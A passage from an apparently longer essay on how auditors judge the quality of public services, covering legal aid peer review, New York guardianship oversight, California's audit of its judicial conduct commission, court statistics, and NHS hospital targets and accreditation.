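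A firm can't fool a peer with extra paperwork as easily as it can fool an assessor with a checklist. A standard letter that sets out a tenant's options may satisfy the checklist, but a housing lawyer will notice if those options don't fit the tenant's case. To produce a file that convinces a peer, the firm has to work out the right advice and apply it to the client's facts, which is much of the job. A fuller file can also make mistakes easier to find. The records are useful in themselves too, because the client can reread the advice and a colleague can take over the case.

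Reviewers can still be misled about anything that happened only in conversation. An adviser may rush through an interview, ignore something important the client said and write an excellent letter based on the wrong facts. An actor posing as the client would catch this, having mentioned the missing fact, but a reviewer with only the file probably would not. File review is also little use where the work leaves hardly any record, as when a court oversees a guardian mainly through yearly accounts.

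Scotland's advocates, the lawyers who specialise in arguing cases in court, kept too few written records for a file review, so the Legal Aid Board and the profession agreed that trained reviewers would watch them at work. An advocate who failed would take part in a mock trial before a real judge. These methods are much closer to a direct test than a file review is, but in 2008 the organisers were still struggling with the practical arrangements.

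### The scheme in 2026

The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) describes the current system in England and Wales. The agency, which succeeded the Commission, has carried out more than 6,600 reviews since 2005. Its reviews cover crime, family, housing, immigration and asylum, and mental health, and it normally reviews each provider every three to five years.

For a first review, the agency draws 15 recently closed files at random, and the reviewer assesses 12 of them. The provider can't choose the files or amend them after the request arrives. Reviewers don't know why the agency picked a provider, and they also review providers with no known problems so that they keep ordinary standards in mind. They still decide the overall rating without a formula, and good work on some files need not make up for poor work on others. A provider that receives either of the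 two lowest ratings is in breach of contract. A different reviewer usually carries out a second review about six months later, on cases that the provider opened after the first rating.

The most obvious objection to peer review is its cost. The agency allows up to 14 hours for a review, including the report, which is more than an hour per file. Providers that fail have to pay for their reviews, but the agency still describes its resources for peer review as limited. But the state spent £734 million on civil legal aid in 2001–02, or roughly £140,000 for each supplier. Compared with that, paying for two days of a solicitor's time every few years is a small expense for finding out whether the advice is competent.

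According to the agency, government statisticians found that 12 files give at least 97.5% confidence that a rating reflects the provider's overall quality. That can only be a claim about sampling, since reviewing more files would not correct for a reviewer who is too lenient. A sample this small can also easily miss a defect that affects only a few of a provider's files.

An independent expert trains the agency's reviewers and compares the ratings they give. Senior reviewers read a fifth of the reports that award threshold competence, to see whether the comments support the rating. Before a failing grade becomes final, a senior reviewer or the expert also confirms that the reviewer followed the correct process. But the people who validate the reports do not see the files, and the process document does not list routine double marking among its checks. These checks are more like the accountants'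 reviews of each other's SOC 2 work than the back-checks in Gujarat.

The checks also work mainly in the provider's favour. A provider with a failing grade can challenge it, and the original reviewer and a senior colleague will then reconsider the rating. By late 2006, providers had made 86 challenges, and reviewers had raised the rating in 15 cases and lowered it in none. Reports with the two highest ratings go straight to the provider. The agency publishes confirmed ratings on a government website, which meets O'Neill's demand for results that the public can understand. But clients have no way to dispute a rating that is too generous. If a second reviewer marked a random fifth of all files afresh, as Gujarat's engineers repeated a fifth of the readings, the agency could find ratings that are too generous as well as those that are too harsh.

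## Can auditors look past the accounts? Evidence from courts

Legal aid reviewers can judge a solicitor's advice because the state that pays for it may open the files. Courts are harder to audit. An outsider can check what a court spends and how many cases it closes, but judges need to decide those cases independently of the rest of government. Some of the people courts are supposed to protect are also unable to complain.

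### Guardianship in New York

A New York judge who finds that an adult can no longer manage alone can appoint a guardian to handle that person's money, health care and housing. More than 28,000 adults in the state have a guardian, according to ProPublica's investigative series *The Unbefriended* (2024). For people with no money and no family or friends to take on the job, judges rely on private lawyers and a small network of loosely regulated organisations.

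In New York, guardians file a report every year, and a court examiner checks it. The New York State Senate's *Examination of initial and annual reports* requires the examiner to review the ward's condition and care, as well as the ward's finances, within thirty days of filing. Examiners can demand proof of any item in the report and question the guardian and other witnesses under oath. If a guardian won't cooperate, the court can reduce the guardian's pay or appoint a replacement. But this section of the law does not require the examiner to meet the ward.

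ProPublica found that, in practice, examiners looked almost exclusively at financial paperwork, even to determine how well a ward was living, and rarely if ever saw the ward. A company called New York Guardianship Services placed one elderly ward in a dilapidated house in Queens with rats, bedbugs and often no heat, and took $450 a month from her small income as its fee. Her emails and the company's own records show that she complained repeatedly, but the company's reports to the court called her living situation "appropriate". ProPublica reports that after its first article came out, a judge ordered the company to repay $5,400, about a year's fees, because it had provided "minimal services, if any" in that time.

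A company executive had told ProPublica that the story was inaccurate, without giving details. The executive also said that examiners scrutinised the company's accounts and reports. The company was citing the audit as evidence of good care, but the examiners' information about that care came largely from the company itself.

### Too few examiners, or the wrong evidence

New York City had 157 examiners for 17,411 wards, or about 111 wards each. Roughly a dozen judges checked the examiners' work, or about 1,450 wards per judge. Examiners earned a few hundred dollars a year for each case, and until a small increase in 2019 their pay had not risen for 14 years. The courts had also lost many of the clerks who read examiners' reports before a judge does, because of budget cuts in 2011. Some reviews took years, and the file of the woman in Queens went four years without one. The statute gives thirty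 days for the examination but sets no deadline for filing the result, and nobody seems to have enforced even the thirty days.

The courts often lacked the financial paperwork too. Jean Callahan and Raquel Romanick, then at Hunter College, examined guardians' financial reporting in 14 New York counties. Newsday reports that guardians must file their first accounts within 90 days of appointment. On average, they filed 111 days late in Nassau County and 162 days late in Suffolk County. The researchers found no accounts in 22% of the Nassau files and 29% of the Suffolk files.

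The shortage of examiners explains the four missing years, and more examiners would have helped with the late and missing reports. But even if the city had hired enough to read every report within thirty days, the reliance on paperwork could still have hidden the rats, because the reports described the woman's housing as "appropriate". An examiner with time to spare might have telephoned her, and she would presumably have mentioned the rats, but nothing in the usual procedure would have prompted the call.

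The two problems are connected, because a few hundred dollars pays a lawyer to do little more than read papers. If a visit took half a day including travel, 111 visits would fill about 55 working days a year. But people other than lawyers can make the visits. In Nashville, social services workers visit wards, read their medical records, and interview their guardians and doctors. Two visitors would also probably agree on whether a ward's home had rats. If each visit cost $300, seeing every ward in New York City once a year would cost about $5.2 million. Visiting a random fifth, the proportion of readings that engineers repeated in Gujarat, would cost about $1 million.

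Sometimes the examiner found the problem and the court failed to act. In another case, one of the city's most prolific guardians was moving $80,000 to $100,000 a year from a ward's accounts to her own private business while collecting fees as his guardian. The court examiner noticed and reported a possible conflict of interest in June 2015. A court clerk underlined those words and drew a star beside them. Legal experts told ProPublica that the arrangement plainly broke state law, but judges let it continue. Honest audits in Gujarat likewise depended on a regulator that would act on them.

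### Inquiries and reforms since 2024

In autumn 2024 the New York courts announced they were appointing a special counsel and a statewide coordinating judge to oversee reforms. By January 2025 the state's attorney general was investigating about half a dozen guardianship organisations, including New York Guardianship Services, according to people familiar with the inquiry.

Her office had done this about ten years earlier, when it found that another organisation, Integral Guardianship Services, had improperly lent its senior staff hundreds of thousands of dollars while wards stayed in nursing homes unnecessarily. Integral repaid the loans and hired a consultant to review its systems, operations and finances. It closed a few years later, leaving hundreds of wards for others to take on. Some of the businesses that succeeded it are among those now under investigation.

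The governor appointed a task force in summer 2025, and in January 2026 legislators introduced the Good Guardianship Act, which follows its recommendations. The bill would provide $15 million a year for nonprofit guardians to serve people who have neither money nor family. In February, ProPublica's *We Found New York’s Guardianship System in Shambles* reported that the governor had not said whether she supported the bill and had put no money for guardianship in her proposed budget. Legislators amended the bill twice in May, and on 27 May it was still in the Senate's finance committee, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *S 8654* (2026). In Empire Report's *The Importance of Good Guardianship*, the bill's Assembly sponsor describes a version that leaves the funding to future budgets.

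More guardians would help. Project Guardianship, a nonprofit that serves as guardian, estimates that at least 1,500 people in the state need a guardian and can't get one. New York Guardianship Services had more than 83 wards per staff member, and researchers treat anything above 20 as a warning sign. But the bill's supporters describe it mainly as a way to provide guardians, not to check on them.

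Karilyn's Law, which protects visits by a ward's family, could also bring more outsiders into wards' homes. It passed both chambers in 2026 and went to the governor, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Palumbo Authored Guardianship Reform Bill Clears Both Chambers*. A visiting daughter would see how the ward lives, which an examiner can't learn from a bank statement. But the wards at greatest risk are often those with no family to visit them.

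### California's judges and the State Auditor

New York's examiners seldom used their legal power to look beyond the accounts, while auditors in California wanted to look further but had to fight for permission.

The California State Auditor examines public bodies at the legislature's request. Its 2015 report, *Judicial Branch of California*, covered the agency that manages the courts' budget. The auditors found about $30 million in questionable pay and business practices over four years. Eight of the agency's nine office directors earned more than the governor, and it kept 66 vehicles without asking its offices to justify them. The courts the auditors surveyed used, on average, only 55% of the agency's services. These findings were useful when budget cuts had closed hundreds of courtrooms, but they had nothing to do with how judges treated the people who appeared before them.

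In August 2016 legislators ordered an audit of the Commission on Judicial Performance, which investigates complaints of misconduct against the state's judges and can discipline them. Activists thought the commission was too lenient, while some judges thought it punished trivial offences too harshly. No outside body had audited it since its creation in 1960.

The commission went to court that autumn to limit the audit. It did not object to a review of its finances, but it wanted to keep auditors from examining its confidential files and how it investigated and decided cases. Its lawyer, in Courthouse News' *Judges' Commission Fights Scope of Audit*, compared this to an auditor asking a court how it resolves cases. SCOCAblog's *Balancing Judicial Independence Against Public Confidence* describes a compromise the commission offered, which would have let auditors examine anything that did not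 involve confidential material, including finances, workload statistics and processes. The State Auditor refused. Under those terms, auditors could have reviewed nearly everything about the commission except whether it investigated complaints properly.

In December 2017 a judge ruled for the commission. She denied the auditors access to the confidential files and barred them from reweighing evidence or second-guessing decisions in individual cases. The State Auditor's lawyer told Courthouse News that the ruling would stop the audit entirely, and promised to appeal.

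### Why judges' independence can justify a limited audit

Organisations often resist scrutiny out of self-interest, but the courts also had a principled reason to resist it. Judges sometimes have to rule against the government or in favour of somebody the public hates. If officials who report to the legislature graded their judgments, a judge with an unpopular case would have reason to worry about the grade. That worry might make the judge less impartial, and impartiality is a large part of what makes a court good. Care homes do not have this problem, since residents lose nothing if staff are kinder because they expect an inspector.

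Courts also have their own way to correct mistakes, the appeal. Even the commission can't change a judge's ruling, and it does not treat a legal error by itself as misconduct. An auditor who regraded judgments would be acting as another appeal court without having heard either side. But appeals are a poor substitute for an audit, because higher courts see only the cases that somebody has the money and determination to pursue.

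SCOCAblog gives other reasons for keeping complaints confidential. Witnesses may fear retaliation, and a baseless complaint can damage a good judge if it becomes public. The blog treats judicial independence and public confidence as zero-sum.

These arguments apply more strongly to a court than to the commission. The commission exists to hold judges to account, and six of its eleven members are neither judges nor lawyers. An auditor can ask whether its investigator telephoned a witness without telling any judge how to decide a case.

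### What the auditors found in the files

The two sides settled in September 2018. According to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), the commission changed its rules so that auditors could read its records, and the legislature changed the law so that the records stayed confidential once auditors had them. This casts doubt on the idea that giving auditors access must sacrifice confidentiality, because they got the files without exposing witnesses or judges to publicity.

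The California State Auditor's *Commission on Judicial Performance* (2019) examines a random sample of 30 investigations completed over five years, spread across the years and the levels of discipline. The auditors found that in 11 of the 30, investigators had not taken all reasonable steps to find out what happened. The commission had closed six of those 11 without discipline and disciplined the judge privately in the other five.

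In one case, a litigant alleged that a judge and a member of the court staff had kept his friends out of a hearing that the law required to be open. The investigator interviewed the litigant and one of the friends, who supported his account, and asked the judge, who denied it. But the investigator never interviewed the court staff, relying instead on a statement that came with the judge's response, and never found out whether security cameras had recorded the incident. Before the commission closed the case, someone watched the judge at work, but only after the judge knew about the investigation, and on days with no similar hearings.

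In another case, witnesses described a judge who made aggressive and intimidating comments from the bench, some possibly criminal. Court reporters thought they had recordings but refused to search them, and the investigator never asked for the files. The commission disciplined the judge for some of the comments and dropped several other allegations.

Each of these would have appeared in workload statistics as one completed investigation. The limited audit the commission offered could still have produced some of the report's other findings, such as that the commission accepted complaints only by post and rented about 600 square feet of office space per employee in central San Francisco. Those criticisms were fair, but less serious than the failure to collect evidence about a threatening judge.

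The auditors managed this without reweighing evidence or questioning the commission's decisions. They checked whether investigators had looked for the evidence, so they didn't need to know whether the accused judge was guilty. This method can miss wrong conclusions, because an investigator can take every reasonable step and still reach one. It also depends on what counts as reasonable. Investigators generally thought the missing steps would have added nothing, while the auditors said the same steps had helped in other investigations. Nobody reopened the 11 cases to see whether the missing steps would have helped.

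The sample was also small. With 11 found in 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. The auditors also spread the sample across levels of discipline, which makes it harder to generalise to the roughly 800 investigations in those years. Even 20% would be a lot for a body whose main job is to investigate.

The auditors were less convincing on the commission's structure than on its files. They wanted one body to investigate judges and another to discipline them, and called this best practice. IAALS's *Investigation of California Commission on Judicial Performance*, an assessment by a legal research institute at the University of Denver, agreed that the audit report clearly documented shortcomings in the commission's work, but objected that reasonable people disagree about the best structure. Most states still used a single body, and about twenty state supreme courts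 had rejected the argument that this denied judges a fair process. A committee that lawmakers set up after the audit also advised against wholesale structural change, according to the Daily Journal's *Committee says CJP should have more power, larger budget* (2023).

The follow-up to the audit was better evidence of what auditors can do with access. The auditors had recommended that the commission's legal adviser regularly review the quality of closed investigations. The commission adopted a policy, completed its first review in February 2020 and reported the recommendation as fully implemented. The auditors then examined the review itself, which a controls audit might not have done, and found that the adviser had failed to resolve problems much like those in the original audit. The California State Auditor's *Report 2016-137 Recommendation 6 Responses* rated the recommendation as only partially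 implemented until 2021, by which time the adviser had done a more thorough second review.

### Two ways to count cases

Few outsiders get to read a court's files this way. Governments rely mainly on statistics to judge how their courts are doing. The largest European collection comes from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, part of the Council of Europe. Every two years, the commission sends member countries a questionnaire of more than 200 questions. *Pitfalls in data gathering to assess judiciaries* (Fabri, 2018) gives the formulas for the commission's main indicators, including the following two.

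clearance rate = resolved cases ÷ incoming cases × 100%

disposition time = 365 × pending cases ÷ resolved cases

A clearance rate below 100% means that the backlog is growing. Disposition time is the estimated number of days the court would need to resolve its pending cases at its current pace. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases in a year, resolves 1,000 and has 250 pending at the end. Its clearance rate is 100% and its disposition time is 365 × 250 ÷ 1,000, or about 91 days. Neither figure depends on whether the judgments were sound.

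Bad work can even improve them. In the invented examples below, each court starts the year with 250 pending cases.

| Court | Incoming | Resolved | Pending at year end | Clearance rate | Disposition time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides carefully | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 100% | 91 days |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 100% | 91 days |
| Cuts hearings short to get through more cases | 1,000 | 1,100 | 150 | 110% | 50 days |
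| Decides badly, so that 100 disputes return as new cases | 1,100 | 1,100 | 250 | 100% | 83 days |

The court in the last row has settled no more disputes than the careful one. It looks faster because 100 of its cases came back and were each counted as resolved a second time. If the losing side appeals to a higher court instead, the extra work may not appear in the first court's figures.

Disposition time can mislead even about delay. A court could decide 1,000 simple cases within days and leave the same 250 difficult ones untouched for years, and the formula would still give 91 days.

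The figures are still useful. Delay harms a parent waiting for a custody decision or a worker waiting for unpaid wages, and a clearance rate well below 100% is a good early warning of it. Like the number of falls in a care home, these figures are reasonable proxies for one part of quality. They become risky when a ministry rewards courts for them without checking the other parts.

The court figures are also less solid than they look, because countries count different things. Fabri reports that Norway's courts also conduct marriages and act as notaries, and that an estimated 25,000 of these transactions a year were counted as "other cases". A marriage takes much less time than a lawsuit, so including marriages tends to make a court look quick. The Czech Republic put electronic payment orders in the same category, while other countries put them elsewhere. In the Netherlands, officials could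 tell whether a case was contested only after the court had disposed of it. The commission that collects the data warns readers that "comparing is not ranking", but the European Union uses much of the data for a yearly scoreboard of its members' justice systems.

### What European courts have tried for quality

Several countries have looked for better measures than case counts. *Quality Management in Courts and in the Judicial Organisations* (Langbroek, Berthier and colleagues, 2010) compared eight European court systems and found that the standards common to all were timeliness and user satisfaction. Satisfaction captures something that case counts miss, but litigants, like legal aid clients, can judge how they were treated better than whether the decision was right, especially since most lawsuits have a losing side.

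Swedish courts drew their standards from discussions of how they were working and did not immediately turn them into measurements. Finland and the German state of Lower Saxony used benchmarks based on good practice. All three kept the information mainly for the local court, so judges had less reason to fear it but outsiders learned less. The Netherlands, France and Slovenia turned their standards into measurable targets. Slovenia went furthest, with a forceful national policy that also covered the quality of judgments.

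Langbroek and colleagues warn that policies of this kind can affect judges' independence so much that judges stop supporting the policies. They also found that local projects had a far better chance of local success than national ones, though Slovenia was an exception. The evidence is thin because it comes from documents and interviews, and they present their conclusions as hypotheses for further research. They did not test whether judgments became sounder in any of the eight systems.

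Some courts were also paying more attention to whether judges decide similar cases alike. An auditor could study this without saying which judge is right. If two judges in the same court give very different sentences for much the same offence, at least one of them probably needs to reconsider. But comparing judges would not reveal a problem they all share, such as being too harsh.

California's auditors suggest another possibility, closer to the mutual visits between courts that Langbroek and colleagues list as a tool of quality management. Judges from elsewhere could read a random sample of closed cases and check whether both sides had a proper chance to speak and whether the judgment answered their main arguments. They would not say who should have won, so they would put much less pressure on the judge's decision than regrading would. A judge who met both standards but got the law wrong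 would still pass, and the losing side would have to appeal.

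## Do good scores go with good care? Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals record which of their patients die, so researchers can check whether hospitals with better ratings have lower death rates. It is harder to check a court's statistics against how well it decides cases, because nobody keeps an agreed count of wrong judgments.

### A hospital with a "good" rating

Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust ran two hospitals in the English Midlands, at Stafford and Cannock, with about 3,000 staff. A trust is an organisation that runs hospitals or other services within the National Health Service. The regulator, the Healthcare Commission, rated every trust each year from "weak" to "excellent" on both quality of services and use of resources. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) lists the trust's quality ratings as "fair" for 2005/06 and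 2006/07 and "good" for 2007/08.

The Healthcare Commission said in a June 2008 press release that the quality rating covered general standards and "outcome indicators such as waiting times". "Outcome" is an odd label for waiting times, since they don't show whether the treatment worked. Trusts first declared how well they met the standards, and the Commission chose where to inspect according to risk. Gubb (2008) pointed out in *Sizing up the Annual Health Check* that a trust could be rated "good" even if it had only "almost met" the core standards and existing national targets.

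The trust's "good" rating came out in October 2008, the month the Commission finished a long investigation into deaths there. The Commission had based the rating largely on the trust's self-assessment, and said on its website that it would review the rating once the investigation was published.

That February, Mid Staffordshire had also passed an assessment by Monitor, a separate regulator, which made it a foundation trust with more control over its own money. Robert Francis, the barrister who led two inquiries into the trust, concluded in his second report, in 2013, that Monitor had concentrated on finances and corporate governance without properly considering whether patients were safe. To prepare for this assessment, the trust had set out to save £10 million in 2006/07, about 8% of its turnover. It cut more than 150 posts, many of them nursing posts, although it already had comparatively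 few staff. The Commission thought the evidence suggested that foundation status had been the trust's top priority. If so, the trust made its care worse while improving what Monitor would assess.

Other bodies relied on the ratings. The local health authority that paid for most of the trust's work had few quality measures of its own and depended partly on the Commission's yearly assessment.

Francis (2010), in *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust*, describes what patients went through in these years. Of the 33 cases he heard oral evidence about, 22 involved serious concerns about help with using the toilet. Staff left patients on commodes for far too long, or in sheets soiled with urine and faeces, and some families took the sheets home to wash. About half of those who gave oral evidence described problems with food and drink, such as staff putting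 a meal out of a patient's reach and later taking it away untouched. Francis chose these cases partly because they illustrated common themes, so the proportions don't show how often such things happened across the trust. A substantial minority of the 966 members of the public who contacted him had only praise for the trust.

### How the failure came to light

The first clear public warning came in April 2007, when the Dr Foster unit, a research group at Imperial College London, published the trust's standardised mortality ratio for 2005/06.

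standardised mortality ratio = 100 × actual deaths ÷ expected deaths

The expected figure is the number of deaths that would be normal for patients with the same mix of ages, diagnoses and other characteristics. Mid Staffordshire's ratio was 127, or 27% more deaths than expected. The trust set up a group to investigate, but it put much of its effort into showing that staff had recorded patients' conditions badly.

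The trust could not support this explanation, though it was plausible, since many high ratios do come from poor data or from failing to allow for how ill the patients were. The Commission received 11 alerts about deaths at the trust, more than it had ever had for one organisation. Among adults admitted as emergencies, the ratio was between 127 and 145 in each of three years. Deaths among patients admitted for planned treatment were not high, which makes a general fault in the records less likely.

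The Healthcare Commission sent investigators to find out what had gone wrong and how many of the patients would have lived with better care, since a ratio can't show either. When they visited the emergency department in May 2008, receptionists with no clinical training were assessing patients on arrival, and could not see the waiting room from their desk. On the ward where patients went next, nurses had not learned to read the heart monitors and had sometimes turned them off. The investigators also read the notes of 30 patients who had died and found that, in many cases, doctors or nurses had fallen short in at least one part of the care.

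Of the 103 patients and relatives who contacted the Commission, 99 were critical. People with a grievance are more likely to get in touch, so that proportion means little by itself. But their accounts matched what the investigators saw on the wards.

Much of the evidence was older than the investigation. The Commission's predecessor had reported in 2002 that nurse numbers were a cause for concern. In a 2006 survey, only 27% of the trust's staff said they would be happy to be treated there, compared with 42% of staff nationally. Patients had been complaining for years about unanswered call bells and missed meals. Managers summarised the complaints for the board under headings such as "communication", and the board remained largely unaware of them.

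### Letting a part stand for the whole

Showing how often good scores mislead takes evidence from more than one hospital. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the targets set for the whole English health service. From 2001, the government gave each organisation a star rating for its performance, based on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public shaming and could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production targets.

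They argue that governing by targets relies on synecdoche, letting a part stand for the whole. For a hospital, the part might be how long patients wait, and the whole is everything the hospital ought to do for them. This works only if the rest doesn't matter or if it improves and worsens along with the measured part.

Few measures of health care are good enough to read like a dial. Most are what Bevan and Hood, borrowing from earlier researchers, call "tin openers", which give a reason to investigate but don't settle what an investigation would find. Bevan and Hood put raw death rates in this group. Officials had no usable data for much of what a hospital does.

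A minister who sees only that a hospital has met a target can't tell whether the hospital is doing well at everything or met the target by neglecting other work, defeating the target's purpose or changing the figures.

At one large hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Staff who filled in incident forms for every patient found that 25 people had lost their sight over two years as a result, which was probably an underestimate. More often, measured performance may have had little to do with the quality of unmeasured care. Bevan and Hood cite a study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult critical care.

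### Targets for ambulances and waiting times

The official figures improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999/2000 some managed only 40%. Once their star ratings depended on this target, even the worst got close to 70%. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings. In March 2003, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on their waiting lists had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, while hardly anyone in England had.

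Other evidence that Bevan and Hood collected was less flattering.

| Target | Official figure | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients leave the emergency department within four hours | 96% in 2004/05 | 77% in a survey of patients |
| Ambulances reach life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Nearly 70% at the worst service in 2002/03 | Signs of altered times at a third of services |
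| Planned admissions happen within 12 months | Almost nobody over the limit in March 2003 | Spot checks of waiting-time data found errors at 19 of 41 trusts and deliberate misreporting at three |

Inspectors could see the altered ambulance times in the pattern of responses. The number of ambulances arriving each minute should fall unevenly after the busiest minutes. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few arrivals just after it, which strongly suggests that somebody had changed the recorded times of late arrivals. Chimney readings in Gujarat similarly clustered just under the legal limit. Services also differed over which calls they counted as life-threatening. The share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%, too wide a range for differences in patients to explain easily.

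Some hospitals brought extra staff into their emergency departments or cancelled operations during the measurement period. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of coming through the door, which left those ambulances unable to answer other calls. To meet a separate target of giving emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

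Waits probably did get shorter, though by less than hospitals reported. The share of surveyed patients who said they had left within four hours rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77%, and hospitals could not have produced that rise by changing their records. Bevan and Hood did not try to estimate how much of the reported progress was real, because the evidence of gaming had come to light haphazardly, through particular inquiries and anecdotes. Nobody systematically audited the data, even though the organisations being assessed supplied much of it. Bevan and Hood called this the "audit hole" and suspected that central government preferred not to look into it.

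They proposed to fill it with proper audits of the data, random visits, and some uncertainty about what assessors would measure and when. But they noted that the system due to replace star ratings would rely more on self-assessment and less on visits. Mid Staffordshire later got its "good" rating under that system.

### The four-hour target and deaths

The many critics of the four-hour target were right about Mid Staffordshire. Managers moved doctors away from seriously ill patients to treat minor cases that were about to exceed four hours. Staff also moved patients to another area to "stop the clock" and then failed to monitor them. National studies of the target are much more favourable.

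Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England to check whether hospitals neglected work outside the waiting-time target or made their waiting times look better than they were. Waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and the researchers found no evidence of the harmful effects that critics had predicted.

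Their sample is much better than a collection of scandals because it includes hospitals where nothing went wrong. But a study of routine data can only find harm that shows up in those data. Mid Staffordshire was one of the 155, and three years of overworked nurses there would hardly change a national average. The gap between official figures and the patient survey also strongly suggests that at least one hospital improved its numbers artificially.

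*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) examines what happened to patients under a policy that began in 2004 and required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours. The target was later lowered to 95%. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, managers risked dismissal if their hospitals did badly.

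Gruber and colleagues used a method called bunching. Without a target, the number of patients leaving in each minute would rise and fall smoothly. In England it jumped just before the four-hour mark. Researchers can use the visits well away from the limit to estimate that smooth curve, then compare it with the real one to work out how much sooner people left because of the target. Bevan and Hood had treated the same jump as a sign of gaming, but Gruber and colleagues used it to measure the target's effect.

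They estimated that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department and that mortality fell by 14%. Doctors also ordered more intensive treatment and admitted more patients, some of them presumably because admission ends the wait counted toward the target. The target therefore saved lives even though it distorted medical decisions.

Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have caused the fall in deaths. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients by how ill they were and how crowded the hospital was. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but did not fall more in the groups whose admissions rose more. They cautioned in a VoxEU column that this comparison, unlike the main estimate, does not establish cause.

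A 14% fall seems large for 21 minutes, but it is more plausible if delay is dangerous for some patients, as a later study suggests. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports on more than five million patients in England. The researchers found that the risk of death rose once patients had waited more than five hours for admission, with one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients delayed to between six and eight hours. Crowded hospitals may be worse in other ways too, so delay may not have caused all these deaths. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used the findings to argue against a plan to abolish the four-hour target.

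A similar rule in Australia had less clear results. Open Forum describes a study of 16 hospitals in which overcrowding fell, but the researchers could not determine whether fewer patients died within 30 days.

Deaths can fall on average while rising at some hospitals, particularly those with too few doctors to treat both the urgent patients and those nearing the four-hour limit, so these findings don't excuse what happened at Mid Staffordshire. A regulator who looked only at the percentage of patients seen within four hours could not have told the hospitals where deaths fell from those where they rose.

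### Accreditation and patients' outcomes

Accreditation resembles an ordinary audit more than a target does. Surveyors from an outside body visit a hospital, check it against a long list of standards and decide whether it passes. The largest accreditor in the United States is the Joint Commission, a private organisation.

In the largest comparison, published in *The BMJ* in 2018, Lam and colleagues followed 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over at about 4,400 American hospitals, 3,337 of which were accredited.

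| | Accredited | Not accredited |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Returned to hospital within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions. The difference in deaths among medical patients did not meet the significance threshold Lam and colleagues had set in advance. Patients were a little happier at hospitals without accreditation. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by another organization.

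To treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, a hospital needs either accreditation or a survey by a state agency. Lam and colleagues were therefore comparing two kinds of inspection, so their results don't show that inspection is useless. Still, a patient choosing between two hospitals would learn very little from knowing whether each is accredited.

*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by its competitor DNV. It found a statistically significant difference in one of 24 outcomes, deaths from heart failure. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 comparisons.

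Other research is more favourable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five found none, and no study found that accreditation did harm overall. But the favourable comparisons of death rates came only from the Joint Commission's and Denmark's programmes.

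The Danish researchers compared hospitals by how fully they met the standards. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* (2021), a Korean study of heart attack patients, reports that the Danish hospitals with high compliance had lower 30-day mortality but no difference in urgent readmissions, and that the Korean results were similar. The degree of compliance can reveal more than a certificate that most hospitals hold. The record check in the invented example of 100 providers revealed so little for the same reason, since nearly all of them passed it.

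Some studies compare accreditation with other proxies. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011) found in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission were more likely to do well on 13 of 16 measures of whether staff gave recommended treatments. Four of the five researchers worked for the Joint Commission, which also collected and published such measures. Giving a recommended drug is closer to good care than having a policy about it, but hospitals that work hard to satisfy an accreditor may also work hard on the measures the accreditor publishes.

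None of these studies assigned accreditation at random. Well-run hospitals may find it easier to meet the standards and would have had fewer deaths anyway. That matters a good deal to a government deciding whether to pay for accreditation, which needs to know whether the process makes hospitals better. Patients only need accreditation to go with better results, so it matters less to them.

### The Dash review of England's regulator

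In April 2009, a few weeks after the report on Mid Staffordshire, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) replaced the Healthcare Commission. The CQC also regulates care homes. After the Francis inquiries, it sent larger and more specialised teams into hospitals and based its ratings on what they saw. In 2024, the government asked Penny Dash, a doctor and health service chair, to find out whether the CQC was working.

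Dash (2024), in *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*, found that internal failings had made the regulator less able to identify poor performance and caused it to lose much of its credibility. She spoke to about 200 managers, carers and clinicians and more than 100 people at the regulator, and reports that virtually all of them had considerable concerns. According to National Health Executive's *Future of the Care Quality Commission determined*, some hospital ratings were more than a decade old and some inspectors had never been in a hospital before. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, called the regulator unfit for purpose.

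Mike Richards, a former chief inspector of hospitals, reviewed the CQC's new assessment method at the same time. He agreed with Dash that the regulator was carrying out far fewer inspections than in earlier years and had not returned to some providers for several years (CQC, 2024).

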